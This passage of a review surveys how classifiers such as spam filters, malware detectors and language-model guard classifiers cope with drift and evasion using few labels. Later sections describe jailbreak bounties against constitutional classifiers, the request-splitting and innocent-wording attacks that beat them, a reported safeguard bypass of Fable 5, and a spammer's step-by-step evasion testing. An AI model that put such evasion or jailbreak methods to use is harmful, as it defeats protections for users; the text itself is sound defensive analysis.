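Han and colleagues compared the adaptive window with fixed ones on two real streams. In the first, the candidates estimated the share of each week's machine-learning preprints that were about deep learning. This share drifted slowly, and the researchers had five labelled papers a week for choosing among the candidates. In the second, which changed more abruptly, ten models predicted the prices of flats in Dubai over 192 months.

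| Window | Preprint topics (squared error × 1,000) | Dubai flats (squared error of log price) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |

The adaptive window was not the best on either stream, and a fixed window of 16 periods matched it on both. The adaptive window's advantage is that it doesn't require knowing in advance that 16 is a reasonable length. The experiments left out the term of the noise estimate that depends on the range of possible losses, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the version that produced these results. Including the term would make the method slower to shorten its window.

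### Weighted voting with random labels

PORTAL and the rolling window both assume some relationship between labelled items and the items that follow. Another line of work makes no such assumption and allows the stream to be any sequence, even one that an opponent chooses as it unfolds. The goal is only for the operator to do nearly as well as the best single candidate in hindsight. The operator's extra loss compared with that candidate is called regret.

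Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, determined how small the regret can be when the number of labels is fixed. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, a textbook, give the method in full. For N candidates, T items and about m labels, it works as follows:

1. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each item, the system draws one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows that candidate's answer.
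3. It then requests the item's label with probability m/T, whatever the item looks like.
4. If it gets a label, it multiplies the weight of every candidate that was wrong by exp(−√(2 ln N / m)).

With ten candidates and 1,000 labels, each mistake a candidate makes on a labelled example reduces its weight by 6.6%. A candidate with 34 more mistakes than another has a tenth of the other's weight.

The expected number of extra errors over the whole stream is at most

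T √(2 ln N / m)

Dividing by T gives the regret per item, which depends on the number of labels but not on the length of the stream. The next table shows the bound for ten candidates.

| Labels | Time at 500 a week | Largest expected regret per item |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 week | 9.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2 weeks | 6.8 points |
| 10,000 | 20 weeks | 2.1 points |
| 26,000 | 1 year | 1.3 points |

Going from ten candidates to a thousand raises the bound by a factor of only 1.7, so an operator has little reason to discard old filters.

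For the mail filter, though, the guarantee is weak. The filter's error rate is 1.2%, and one that never flagged anything would have an error rate of 2%, so a guarantee of staying within 1.3 points after a year of labelling rules out very little. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point to a better bound for cases in which the best candidate makes few mistakes. For the mail filter, that bound is about 0.4 points after a year, before a constant factor that they don't specify. These bounds apply to the average over the system's random choices. Their guarantee for a single run, at 95% probability, is about 19 points for ten candidates and 10,000 labels, which is too large to be useful.

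No method can do much better in the worst case. Suppose one of two candidates always answers "malicious", the other always answers "harmless", and the true labels are tosses of a slightly biased coin. If the bias is about 1/(4√m), then m labels are too few to tell reliably which way it is biased. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use this example to prove that every method has a regret of at least 0.14 T/√m on some sequence. For 10,000 labels, that is 0.14 percentage points per item, compared with an upper bound of 1.2 points for two candidates. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√m, so they differ only by a constant factor.

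The upper bound holds even if attackers see and adapt to every earlier choice and label request, as long as they commit to each message before the system decides whether to label it. This is why label requests, like the timing of audits, have to be random.

Drawing a new candidate for each message would be awkward in practice, because two copies of the same email could be classified differently. The textbook has a "lazy" version that keeps the same candidate at least until the next label arrives. The same bound holds for this version, but only if the opponent fixes the whole sequence in advance. It therefore doesn't cover spammers who can work out which filter is running and know it will stay in place for the next thousand messages.

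Regret compares the system with each candidate on the mail that actually arrived. But attackers who react to the classifier would have sent different mail if the operator had used that candidate throughout. Low regret therefore doesn't mean that the system did about as well as the best candidate would have done if deployed from the start.

### Random requests or disagreements?

Random requests waste most labels on items where all the candidates agree, and disagreement labelling avoids this. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) combine random requests with disagreement labelling in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*. Their method requests an item's label with a probability close to 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of the total weight held by candidates that classify the item as malicious. This formula gives 1 when the weight is evenly split, 0.36 when 90% of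 it is on one side, and 0.04 when 99% is.

The worst-case regret bound is provably the same as if the operator had labelled every item. If one candidate is clearly better than the others throughout, the method soon gives it most of the weight and needs only about √T labels, up to factors that depend on the size of that candidate's lead. In the worst case, the number of labels still grows in proportion to T, as it must for any method with a guarantee this strong.

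The mail operator can't cap the number of labels this method requires. Two filters with equal weights that disagree on 3,000 messages a day would trigger 3,000 label requests a day, about 42 times the operator's labelling budget. Labelling only a random fraction of the disagreements would reduce that number, but the method's guarantee would no longer hold.

### Weighting Gaussian processes by their forecasts

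The same weighting can be used to choose among statistical models of the filter's performance. In the earlier example with two audits, the forecast for week 6 depended heavily on the kernel, and the audits could not show which kernel was right. IE-GP, the method in *Incremental Ensemble Gaussian Processes* (Lu, Karanikolas and Giannakis, 2021), avoids choosing one kernel by running several Gaussian processes with different kernels. After each new observation, it multiplies each process's weight by the probability density that the process's forecast had given to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the individual forecasts.

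Suppose the four kernels from that example start with equal weights, and an audit in week 6 finds recall of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.02. The slowest kernel, with a length-scale of twelve weeks, had forecast 0.87 with a narrow band, so its weight falls from 25% to 7%. The other three had allowed for more change, and their weights rise to about 30% each. This third audit provides evidence against the slowest kernel that the first two could not.

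Each Gaussian process uses random features, a fixed set of randomly chosen sine and cosine waves that approximate its kernel, so each update takes the same amount of computation however much data came before. In tests with eleven kernels, IE-GP or a variant that lets each function drift had the lowest error on all three regression datasets. On one of these, it took less than 0.3% of the running time of its closest competitor. In classification, it had the lowest error on two of three datasets. On the third, another method had lower error but took over a hundred times as long.

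Lu and colleagues also consider the case where no Gaussian process with any of these kernels generated the data. They measure loss by the negative logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to each outcome, and compare the ensemble's total loss with that of the best single fixed function in hindsight. The difference, called regret, grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. Using M kernels instead of one adds ln M to the total loss regardless of the number of observations, or about 2.4 for eleven kernels.

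This result is best supported when the comparison is with functions that the random features can express. Extending it to every function that a kernel allows requires an approximation error that shrinks as the data grow. If the number of features is fixed, the probability that the bound holds then drops to zero as the data grow. The method also assumes that the operator sees every outcome. An operator could run it on labelled items alone, but the bound would then cover only those items.

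Multiplying weights adapts slowly when the best candidate changes, because a kernel or filter that has done badly for a long time has almost no weight left and needs an equally long run of success to recover. IE-GP even drops any kernel whose weight falls below 10⁻¹⁶, to save time. If the candidates were old spam filters, this could remove one that was needed again when an old attack came back. A switching version of IE-GP moves a little weight from every candidate to all the others at each step, so that every candidate keeps enough weight to recover. If the best candidate changes three times in a year's 26,000 labels, this adds about 30 to the bound on total loss, or 0.001 per label. On the classification datasets, the switching version did about as well as the plain one, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the data containing hardly any switches. Its benefit on real data is therefore untested.

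### When every candidate misses the attack

All these methods rank the candidates against each other. Suppose week 6 in the audit example had instead shown recall of 0.45, as in the attack that left the flags unchanged. The ensemble would have moved more than 99.9% of its weight to the kernel with a length-scale of one week. That kernel's forecast would have been off by eight standard deviations, but the others would have been off by more.

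Choosing among filters has the same weakness. If the operator has ten filters, and all of them let through the 2,000 disguised messages a day, every filter's recall may be about 45%. Regret is still zero if the operator is using the best of the ten, because an error that every candidate makes doesn't affect regret. Minimizing regret therefore doesn't require finding such errors. If the operator labels only messages on which the filters disagree, the labels will never include a disguised message. In Castro and colleagues' theory, the smallest labelling probability allowed for an item on which all candidates agree is zero.

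If labels were requested purely at random, about ten of a week's 500 would be for disguised messages. Every candidate would lose the same share of its weight for them, so the ranking would not change and a dashboard showing only the weights would look normal. The operator also has to track the number of errors.

Splitting the budget therefore makes sense. In the example at the start of this section, 100 labels a week on disagreements are more than enough to pick the better filter. The other 400 can go to a random audit of mail that the filter in use let through. During the attack, this audit would find at least five misses in about 95% of weeks, compared with almost 99% if it used all 500 labels. If the audit raises the alarm and none of the candidates catches the mail it found, the operator needs to train a new candidate.

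## Can the classifier itself be retrained from a few labels?

Training a new mail filter can mean setting thousands or millions of weights, while a week's audit supplies only about ten examples of the disguised messages. Researchers have two main ways to train with so few labels. Active learning selects the items whose labels should improve the classifier most and has experts label those. Pseudo-labelling treats the classifier's own confident answers as labels, which adds thousands of training examples without more work from the experts. Most of the evidence comes from malware detection, where large dated collections of apps let researchers replay years of drift.

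### Choosing which items experts label

Uncertainty sampling, the simplest form of active learning, picks the items with scores closest to 0.5 for labeling. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) compared it with random sampling on two collections of Android apps, with 50 labels a month. The classifier was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. On apps from 2019 to 2021, random sampling gave an F1 score of 0.625 and uncertainty sampling gave 0.813. On APIGraph, a collection from 2012 to 2018, the scores were 0.792 and 0.887.

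Uncertainty sampling selects the cases the classifier is least sure about, so the operator can't use those labels to measure overall performance and still needs a random audit. It would also skip the disguised mail, because the classifier scores that mail near zero.

*CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) tries to reach such items by adding a measure of novelty. For each unlabelled app, the system computes the classifier's confidence, the gap between the probabilities of the two classes, and the distance to the nearest labelled app in the network's internal representation. It rescales all three to run from 0 to 1, adds them into a score that rises with uncertainty and distance, and sends the highest-scoring apps to experts. With only two classes, the confidence and the gap become the same number after rescaling, so the score counts uncertainty twice and novelty once.

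The distance would help with a disguise that looks unlike anything the operator has labelled, but not with a close copy of a supplier invoice.

Haque and colleagues tested the system on four collections of Android apps. The table gives average monthly F1 scores. The last column shows the scores of Chen, Ding and Wagner's active-learning method on the same data.

| Collection | Never updated | 50 labels a month | 400 labels a month | Chen and colleagues' method, 400 labels |
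|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph, 2012–2018 | 0.672 | 0.901 | 0.935 | 0.924 |
| Chen-AZ, 2019–2021 | 0.594 | 0.727 | 0.827 | 0.755 |
| LAMDA, 2013–2025 | 0.309 | 0.709 | 0.777 | 0.430 |
| MaMaDroid, 2013–2025 | 0.262 | 0.309 | 0.449 | 0.300 |

On APIGraph, the first 50 labels a month raised the score by 23 points, and the next 350 added only three. On MaMaDroid, the detector still missed 53% of malware with 400 labels a month. Haque and colleagues built the MaMaDroid collection from LAMDA's apps but described each app by different features. Malware is also rarer in this collection, which lowers F1, so the features alone don't explain the gap between the last two rows.

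Fresh labels improved the score far more than additional old ones. The never-updated detector had labels for 40% of the first year's apps. On LAMDA, raising that share to 90% added about 43,000 labels but moved the score only from 0.309 to 0.331. Adding 50 new labels a month and retraining monthly brought the score to 0.709, with fewer than 6,000 new labels over the whole test.

These budgets are small only relative to the collections. On APIGraph, 50 labels a month cover about 1.3% of the apps, while the mail operator can label 0.07% of its messages. The detector also started with about 12,000 labelled apps from the first year. These results concern keeping a trained classifier current with few labels, which is easier than building one from few labels.

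### Training on the classifier's own answers

CITADEL also trains on unlabelled apps. It represents each app by yes-or-no features, such as whether the app can send text messages. For an unlabelled app, it flips each feature with a probability of 1% and runs the classifier on the result. If the classifier is at least 95% confident, its answer becomes the app's pseudo-label. CITADEL then flips each of the original features with a probability of 5% and trains the classifier to give the same answer for this version.

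Suppose a malicious app has one feature that the classifier already associates with malware and one that is new. When the random flips remove the familiar feature, the classifier can reproduce its earlier prediction only by relying on the new one. It learns to associate the new feature with malware, even though no expert has labelled an app with that feature.

The alterations have to suit the data. When Haque and colleagues used the same technique with alterations designed for images, the resulting classifier flagged no malware in any of the four collections.

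ADAPT, a method from Alam and colleagues, sets a different confidence threshold for each class. An app needs a harmless probability of about 0.96 to 0.98 to get a "harmless" pseudo-label, but a malicious probability of only 0.63 to 0.70 to get a "malicious" one. The thresholds shift with the classifier's average confidence in each month's data. The reasoning is that malware changes faster than ordinary software, so a new variant often gets a middling score. Developers of harmless apps have no motive to evade detection, so even weak signs of malware are useful evidence.

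The next table shows XGBoost's F1 scores when ADAPT retrained it with no new expert labels. The last column shows its scores after retraining on true labels.

| Files | Never updated | Pseudo-labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2019–2021 | 0.449 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
| Android apps, 2012–2018 | 0.665 | 0.732 | 0.855 |
| Windows programs, 2019–2020 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Windows programs, 2018 | 0.923 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
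| PDF files, 2012 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

The last column isn't an upper limit, because it leaves out some of ADAPT's other training techniques. Labeling fifty uncertain samples a month gave higher scores than those in that column on both Android collections.

Once an operator has those 50 labels, pseudo-labels add little. They raised F1 from 0.813 to 0.817 on the newer apps and from 0.887 to 0.894 on the older ones. On the older apps, the share of malware missed fell from 15.8% to 9.6%, but the false positive rate rose from 0.36% to 0.79%. With the same changes, the mail filter would catch about 125 more malicious messages each day and raise about 420 more false alarms.

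Pseudo-labels can also make a classifier much worse. If the classifier confidently mislabels an example, the mistake enters the training data, and the next version repeats it with more confidence. Researchers call this self-poisoning. In Alam and colleagues' tests, an older method that keeps updating a set of decision trees on its own predictions scored 0.297 on the PDF files and missed 80% of the malicious ones. A similar set of trees without updates scored 0.980.

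Pseudo-labelling helps an attacker who gets past the filter. The disguised messages score about 0.002, so the filter is 99.8% confident that they are harmless, which is above the threshold in both CITADEL and ADAPT. In one week, 14,000 of them would enter the training data as harmless mail, while the audit would label only about ten as harmful. Retraining would then make the filter more confident that such messages are harmless, and the following week's pseudo-labels would repeat the error. The operator could leave out unlabelled messages that resemble the ones the audit found, but if the disguise is good, this would also remove real invoices from the training data.

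Alam and colleagues don't test deliberate evasion, and they leave open how to stop attackers who plant items to corrupt the training labels. Their method also needs the data to change gradually enough that most of the classifier's answers are still right at each update, but Haque and colleagues describe malware drift as often abrupt.

### When to retrain

Both systems retrain every month. An operator could instead retrain only after a drift alarm, which saves computing time, and also labels if the alarm needs none. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared the two schedules on five families of Android malware. They sorted each family's samples by date and split them into batches of 50. In each batch, the first 30 samples were available for training and the last 20 for testing.

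One of their alarms groups the samples from two neighbouring batches into clusters and measures how clearly the clusters separate. It goes off when this measure changes by more than a set amount from one pair of batches to the next. With a small neural network as the classifier, average accuracy was 82.5% without retraining, 96.7% with retraining on every batch and 94.8% with retraining only after an alarm. Using the alarm avoided about 58% of the retraining. Another alarm, which learns the region where most of a batch lies and tracks the share of samples outside it, generally did better.

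The task was easier than malware detection in several ways. The classifiers only had to distinguish between two malware families, only one of which changed over time, and the data included no harmless apps. Labels were available immediately, since each retrained model was tested on the 20 samples that came right after its 30 training samples. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned the classifiers on the test samples because they had no separate set for tuning, and they describe the results as an upper bound on performance.

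If retraining depends on an alarm that monitors only the inputs, disguised mail could get through without triggering it, and the old filter would stay in place. Retraining on a fixed schedule avoids this problem, but only if the new labels include some of the disguised messages.

### Evasion after adaptation

A detector that keeps up with drift might still be easy to fool on purpose. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested this with AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to learn from few labels. AdvDA learns to classify old and new samples correctly while representing them so similarly that a second network can't distinguish old from new. Each month, the researchers retrained it on a fixed set of old samples and 500 randomly chosen, labeled new ones, then tested it on the next month's malware. They chose 500 because with fewer labels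 the detector was unusable at low false positive rates. The malware dates from 2024, and in a typical month between a quarter and a half of its families had not appeared the month before.

They tried two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker knows the whole classifier and slightly changes its numerical inputs. In the second, the attacker sees only the classifier's score and alters the program itself without breaking it. As a defence, the researchers trained AdvDA further on samples that one of the attacks had altered. The table shows how many previously detected samples then evaded the classifier.

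| Further training | Altered input numbers | Altered programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% |
| On altered input numbers | as low as 3% | no consistent improvement |
| On altered programs | 100% | 5% |

Adapting to drift therefore gave no protection against the first attack. It may also have done little to keep the second attack's success rate down to 13%. The same attack beat another detector more than 90% of the time, but Li, Akil and Bertino attribute AdvDA's lower figure to the kind of neural network it uses. The test included only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught, so evasion could be more common among samples that a single version only just catches.

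Training against one attack did not protect against the other, and did not always protect against a stronger form of the same attack. Versions trained on altered samples from both old and new malware let through 2% to 5% of samples on average when the attacker's changes were the size used in training. When the changes were four times as large, one of these versions let through 70% of samples at a false positive rate of 2%.

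Adding altered copies of the old malware strengthened the defence, lowering the program attack's success rate from 5% to 3%. But it also cut detection of unaltered malware by 32% to 44% and made each update take 77 times as long as it did with undefended AdvDA.

### Turning written rules into training data

A company that guards a language model may begin with a single label, because the first sign of a new attack is often one report from a researcher. Its engineers can't wait for hundreds of real examples. They can, however, describe in words what the classifier should block and have a language model write the examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, present Anthropic's version of this approach:

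1. Engineers write a list of rules, called a constitution, that describes restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the restricted side includes acquiring controlled chemicals, and the permitted side includes explaining school chemistry.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests that fit each rule, along with answers. The rule behind a request provides its label.
3. Software translates and paraphrases these texts and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
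4. Engineers train one classifier on requests and another on answers, adding ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms. The second classifier gives a new score after every word or part of a word, so it can stop an answer halfway.

The mail operator could do something similar. An analyst might use the ten disguised messages in the audit to write one rule describing fake invoices that ask for payment to a new bank account, and another describing genuine invoices. A language model could then write thousands of messages to fit each rule. This would avoid most of the labelling, but it assumes that the rules correctly separate fake invoices from genuine ones and that the generated fakes resemble what attackers send.

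Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict for ordinary use.

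A later version, with rules about chemical weapons, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 24%. It blocked more than 95% of 5,681 simulated attacks that used alterations absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the language model's own safety training. The paid testers never attacked this version, however, so the evidence of resistance to determined people and the evidence of a tolerable refusal rate come from different systems.

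*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing found in this generation of classifiers. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and placed them within a harmless-looking text. Others had the language model word its answer so that it seemed innocent without the question. The paper's main remedy is a classifier that reads the answer together with the question.

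That classifier takes a lot of compute to run on every exchange, so the final system works in two stages. The first applies a simple formula to the guarded model's internal activations, which the model computes anyway. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores. In a month of real traffic in December 2025, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

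The next table compares the systems. An attack is high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk attacks found | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
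| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. Even if the final system were no more resistant than the previous generation, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 high-risk attacks found across the two systems would be against the final one. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, but a bounty programme only measures how well a system resists the people who join it. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the earlier two-stage system either, while experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

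### One reported attack on Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, on June 9, 2026. Classifiers blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

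Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because it found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

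The company nevertheless trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique.

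The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. Some increase is to be expected, because engineers can learn from a reported attack what to block, but not which similar requests are harmless. For example, a request to find and fix a vulnerability can look much like preparation to exploit one.

Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The margin works like a lower threshold on the mail filter. If a jailbreak moves the effective boundary a little, the attacker gains access only to requests inside the margin. Anthropic says the Amazon technique is a jailbreak of this kind.

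Engineers can narrow the margin later by rewriting the rules. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes how the company spelled out harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Anthropic checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and research requests with possible harmful uses, but did not publish the share the classifier missed.

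### What a 99% block rate measures

The figure of over 99% covers only attempts that use the technique the new classifier was trained to stop. Like a test on last month's spam, it doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop the next technique. People looking for a new technique try variations until one gets through, so the attacks they end up using are the ones the classifier misses.

Even for the known technique, the block rate applies to each attempt. If 1% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, someone who made 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but too little detail to help an attacker. Still, the block rate per attempt is higher than the share of persistent attackers the classifier stops.

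The earlier experiments show that results can differ greatly from one attack to another. Evasion of Li, Akil and Bertino's detector rose from 5% to 100% when the attacker changed methods. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers did well even on alterations held back from training, a harder test than testing on the reported technique alone, but testers still found two new ways past that generation of classifiers.

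A better measure needs people who attack the classifier after its release and can adapt to what it blocks. Anthropic set up a programme for researchers to report new jailbreaks of Fable 5, and expects them to find some. It is also working with other companies to draft a severity scale, which would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and to use. The scale could help engineers decide which reports justify retraining and the false alarms that come with it.

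The random audit does part of this for the mail filter. Suppose the operator retrains on the fake invoices and the new filter catches 99% of them. Missed messages fall from 2,200 a day to about 220, and a weekly audit of 500 messages finds about one of them. If the attackers then switch all 2,000 messages to another disguise that gets through, the audit will again find about eleven, while the filter will still catch 99% of the old fake invoices in a test.

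## Is the drift that attackers cause smooth?

MLDemon, IUPM and a Gaussian process over time all assume that performance changes gradually. If attackers change their methods gradually, last week's labels still describe most of this week's mail, but if they switch disguises overnight, many of those labels describe attacks that have stopped. Researchers disagree about which is more common. Most of their evidence comes from malware, and little of it directly measures how fast attacks change.

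*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines the width of a drift as the time from its start to its end. An abrupt drift has a width of zero. In a gradual drift, old and new patterns coexist while a growing share of items follows the new pattern. In an incremental drift, a single pattern changes continuously. A disguise that spreads from one spammer to the next would cause gradual drift, while a spammer who keeps editing one template would cause incremental drift.

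### Slow for messages, fast for labels

As Ginart and colleagues argue in defence of MLDemon, traffic is usually so heavy that very little changes from one request to the next.

By MLDemon's definition, an attack that halves the mail filter's recall in a day can count as smooth. Suppose attackers phase in their 2,000 disguised messages evenly over a day in which the filter receives 100,000 messages. About 2% of the traffic changes over the day, or 0.0000002 per message, which is a fifth of the middle value of Δ in the earlier table of labelling gaps.

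But the operator labels only 71 messages that day. At that rate, the operator collects about 3,000 labels during a change that takes six weeks and about 140 during one that takes two days. Updating a filter therefore depends on whether attackers change slowly compared with the time it takes to collect enough labels to notice.

Ginart and colleagues didn't measure how fast their eight test streams changed. Only one stream, an inbox of 7,400 emails from the early 2000s, contained spam. They also couldn't observe the classifier's true accuracy directly, so they used its average accuracy over the last 100 items, which makes any sudden jump look like a gradual change over 100 items.

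### Two claims about malware

Alam and colleagues, who developed the pseudo-labelling method ADAPT, write that malware data typically shift gradually. In two collections of Android apps, they measured how far each month's apps were from the training data. One measure was the smallest total change needed to turn one set of apps into the other, and the second compared how a trained neural network represented the two sets. Both distances grew over the first year of testing.

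This is evidence of accumulating change, but it shows little about how any one attacker behaves. Each distance covers a whole month of apps, including harmless ones, which make up nine in ten apps in APIGraph, one of the two collections. So a malware family that changed its code overnight might change the curve only slightly. Alam and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to assume gradual change, because it is required by the error bounds they extend for classifiers trained on their own predictions.

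In the CITADEL paper, Haque and colleagues call malware drift "often abrupt and unpredictable". Their example is malware that switches from sending stolen data by text message to using encrypted web requests, which changes its features but not its purpose. A developer could make that switch in a single release. But they give no dates for the example, and their main experiments report scores averaged over all test months, which don't show when any decline happened.

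Four of the same researchers had earlier helped build LAMDA, a much larger collection of apps. The paper introducing LAMDA describes concept drift as "gradual shifts". The paper's data are more informative than either description.

### Twelve years of Android apps

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out the rest. They trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, held back the last month of each year for testing, and never updated the detectors. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

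| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

F1 fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, rose again from 2018 to the period 2019–2022, and fell sharply between 2023 and 2024, so the decline was less steady than these averages suggest. The detectors never changed, so the recovery must have come from changes in the apps.

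The first drop in LightGBM's recall was very large. Haque and colleagues report its average recall for 2016–2017 and the spread across years and repeated runs. If the runs gave similar results, these figures imply that LightGBM caught about 80% of malware in 2016 and about 20% in 2017.

The second drop is harder to interpret because malicious apps become scarce in the collection, falling from 41,648 in 2022 to 7,892 in 2023, 794 in 2024 and 23 in 2025. At a false positive rate of 1.3%, LightGBM would raise about 620 false alarms on the harmless apps of 2024, so its F1 could not exceed 0.72 even if it caught every malicious app. The same calculation gives a maximum F1 of 0.07 for 2025. For 2017 the maximum is 0.97, so a shortage of malware doesn't explain the first drop.

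LAMDA is therefore good evidence that decline is not steady, but much weaker evidence that it is abrupt. A fall of 60 points between one year and the next could have happened in a single day or gradually, at about 0.16 points a day.

Malware families, which are groups of related malicious apps, come and go just as unevenly. Between 2013 and 2022, the number of new families per year ranged from 43 in 2021 to 259 in 2019. It then fell to 37 in 2023 and 14 in 2024, when the collection held far less malware. Only ten families appear in every year up to 2024. At least 195 families were missing from the collection in 2021 and returned in 2022, since it has 295 families from 2021 but 490 of the 2022 families had appeared in some earlier year. Some of the missing families may have stayed active in 2021 without any of their apps entering the collection.

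### Two families behind one decline

In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes of one such decline. They trained a detector on the first six months of a collection of Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and tested it on the rest, using the five largest malware families. For each test month, they also trained a second detector whose training data included half of that month's apps, and compared the two detectors on the other half. For the months when the second detector's lead grew fastest, they checked which families it caught that the original missed.

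Two families, Dnotua and Airpush, accounted for most of the decline, and they drifted in different ways. Dnotua was absent from the training months and became common in about month 31 of testing, around January 2017. Detectors trained on any one of the other four families caught at most 1.2% of it. But a detector trained on the first six months in which Dnotua was common caught 98.7% of the Dnotua apps in the remaining months, so the family hardly changed after it appeared. Airpush was present from the start and kept changing. A detector trained on its early apps caught only 51% of the later ones.

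*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) identifies changes within families as the main source of malware drift. Airpush fits that description, but Dnotua's arrival alone made the detector perform worse. In LAMDA, too, Dnotua's features fluctuated strongly around 2017 and 2018, so the family may have contributed to the drop there, although Haque and colleagues don't test this.

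The arrival of Dnotua is the clearest example of a jump in these malware studies, but the counts are monthly, so they can't distinguish a one-day launch from a build-up over several weeks. Chow and colleagues also warn that an analysis like theirs may end up explaining how the apps were collected. This is a serious possibility because Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, found striking differences in detector performance between two Android datasets that cover the same period.

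### Testing before release

Attackers are likely to cause jumps even if they improve their methods slowly, because they can refine malware before releasing it. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that malware developers often submit early versions to public services such as VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus scanners. They use the results to revise the program until no scanner flags it.

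A spammer could do the same with the mail filter:

1. The spammer rents a mailbox protected by the same commercial filter and sends a draft there.
2. The filter blocks the draft, so the spammer changes the wording, the link or the layout and tries again.
3. Over forty drafts, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.01. The spammer sees only that the later drafts arrive.
4. The spammer discards everything the filter blocked and sends the finished version to the operator's users.

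The spam score fell gradually during the spammer's testing, but the operator receives the old template on Monday and the finished disguise on Tuesday. Labelling cannot reveal the versions in between, because they never reached the operator's users. Berruz Chungata and colleagues call abrupt drift the easiest kind to detect, but that may not apply here, because the spammer chose the new message for its ability to pass as ordinary mail.

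Private testing works only if the test filter behaves like the real one. If an operator retrains a commercial filter on local mail, the rented mailbox becomes a less reliable test. The attacker would then have to test on the operator's own system, as in the attack that Sethi and Kantardzic simulate. The drafts would then appear in the operator's traffic, but they would still be hard to find. If the attacker sent forty drafts in a week and all of them got through, an audit of 500 messages would have about a 3% chance of including at least one.

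Saul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that detectors decline gradually. In their tests on Windows programs, a detector that used only the contents of files fell from an F1 of 0.975 to 0.91 in a year. Trident, which also uses records of what each program does when it runs, stayed at 0.975. How fast drift appears therefore depends partly on which features the classifier uses. The slow fall could also occur if malware developers test their programs privately before release, because many developers may have released finished versions at different times.

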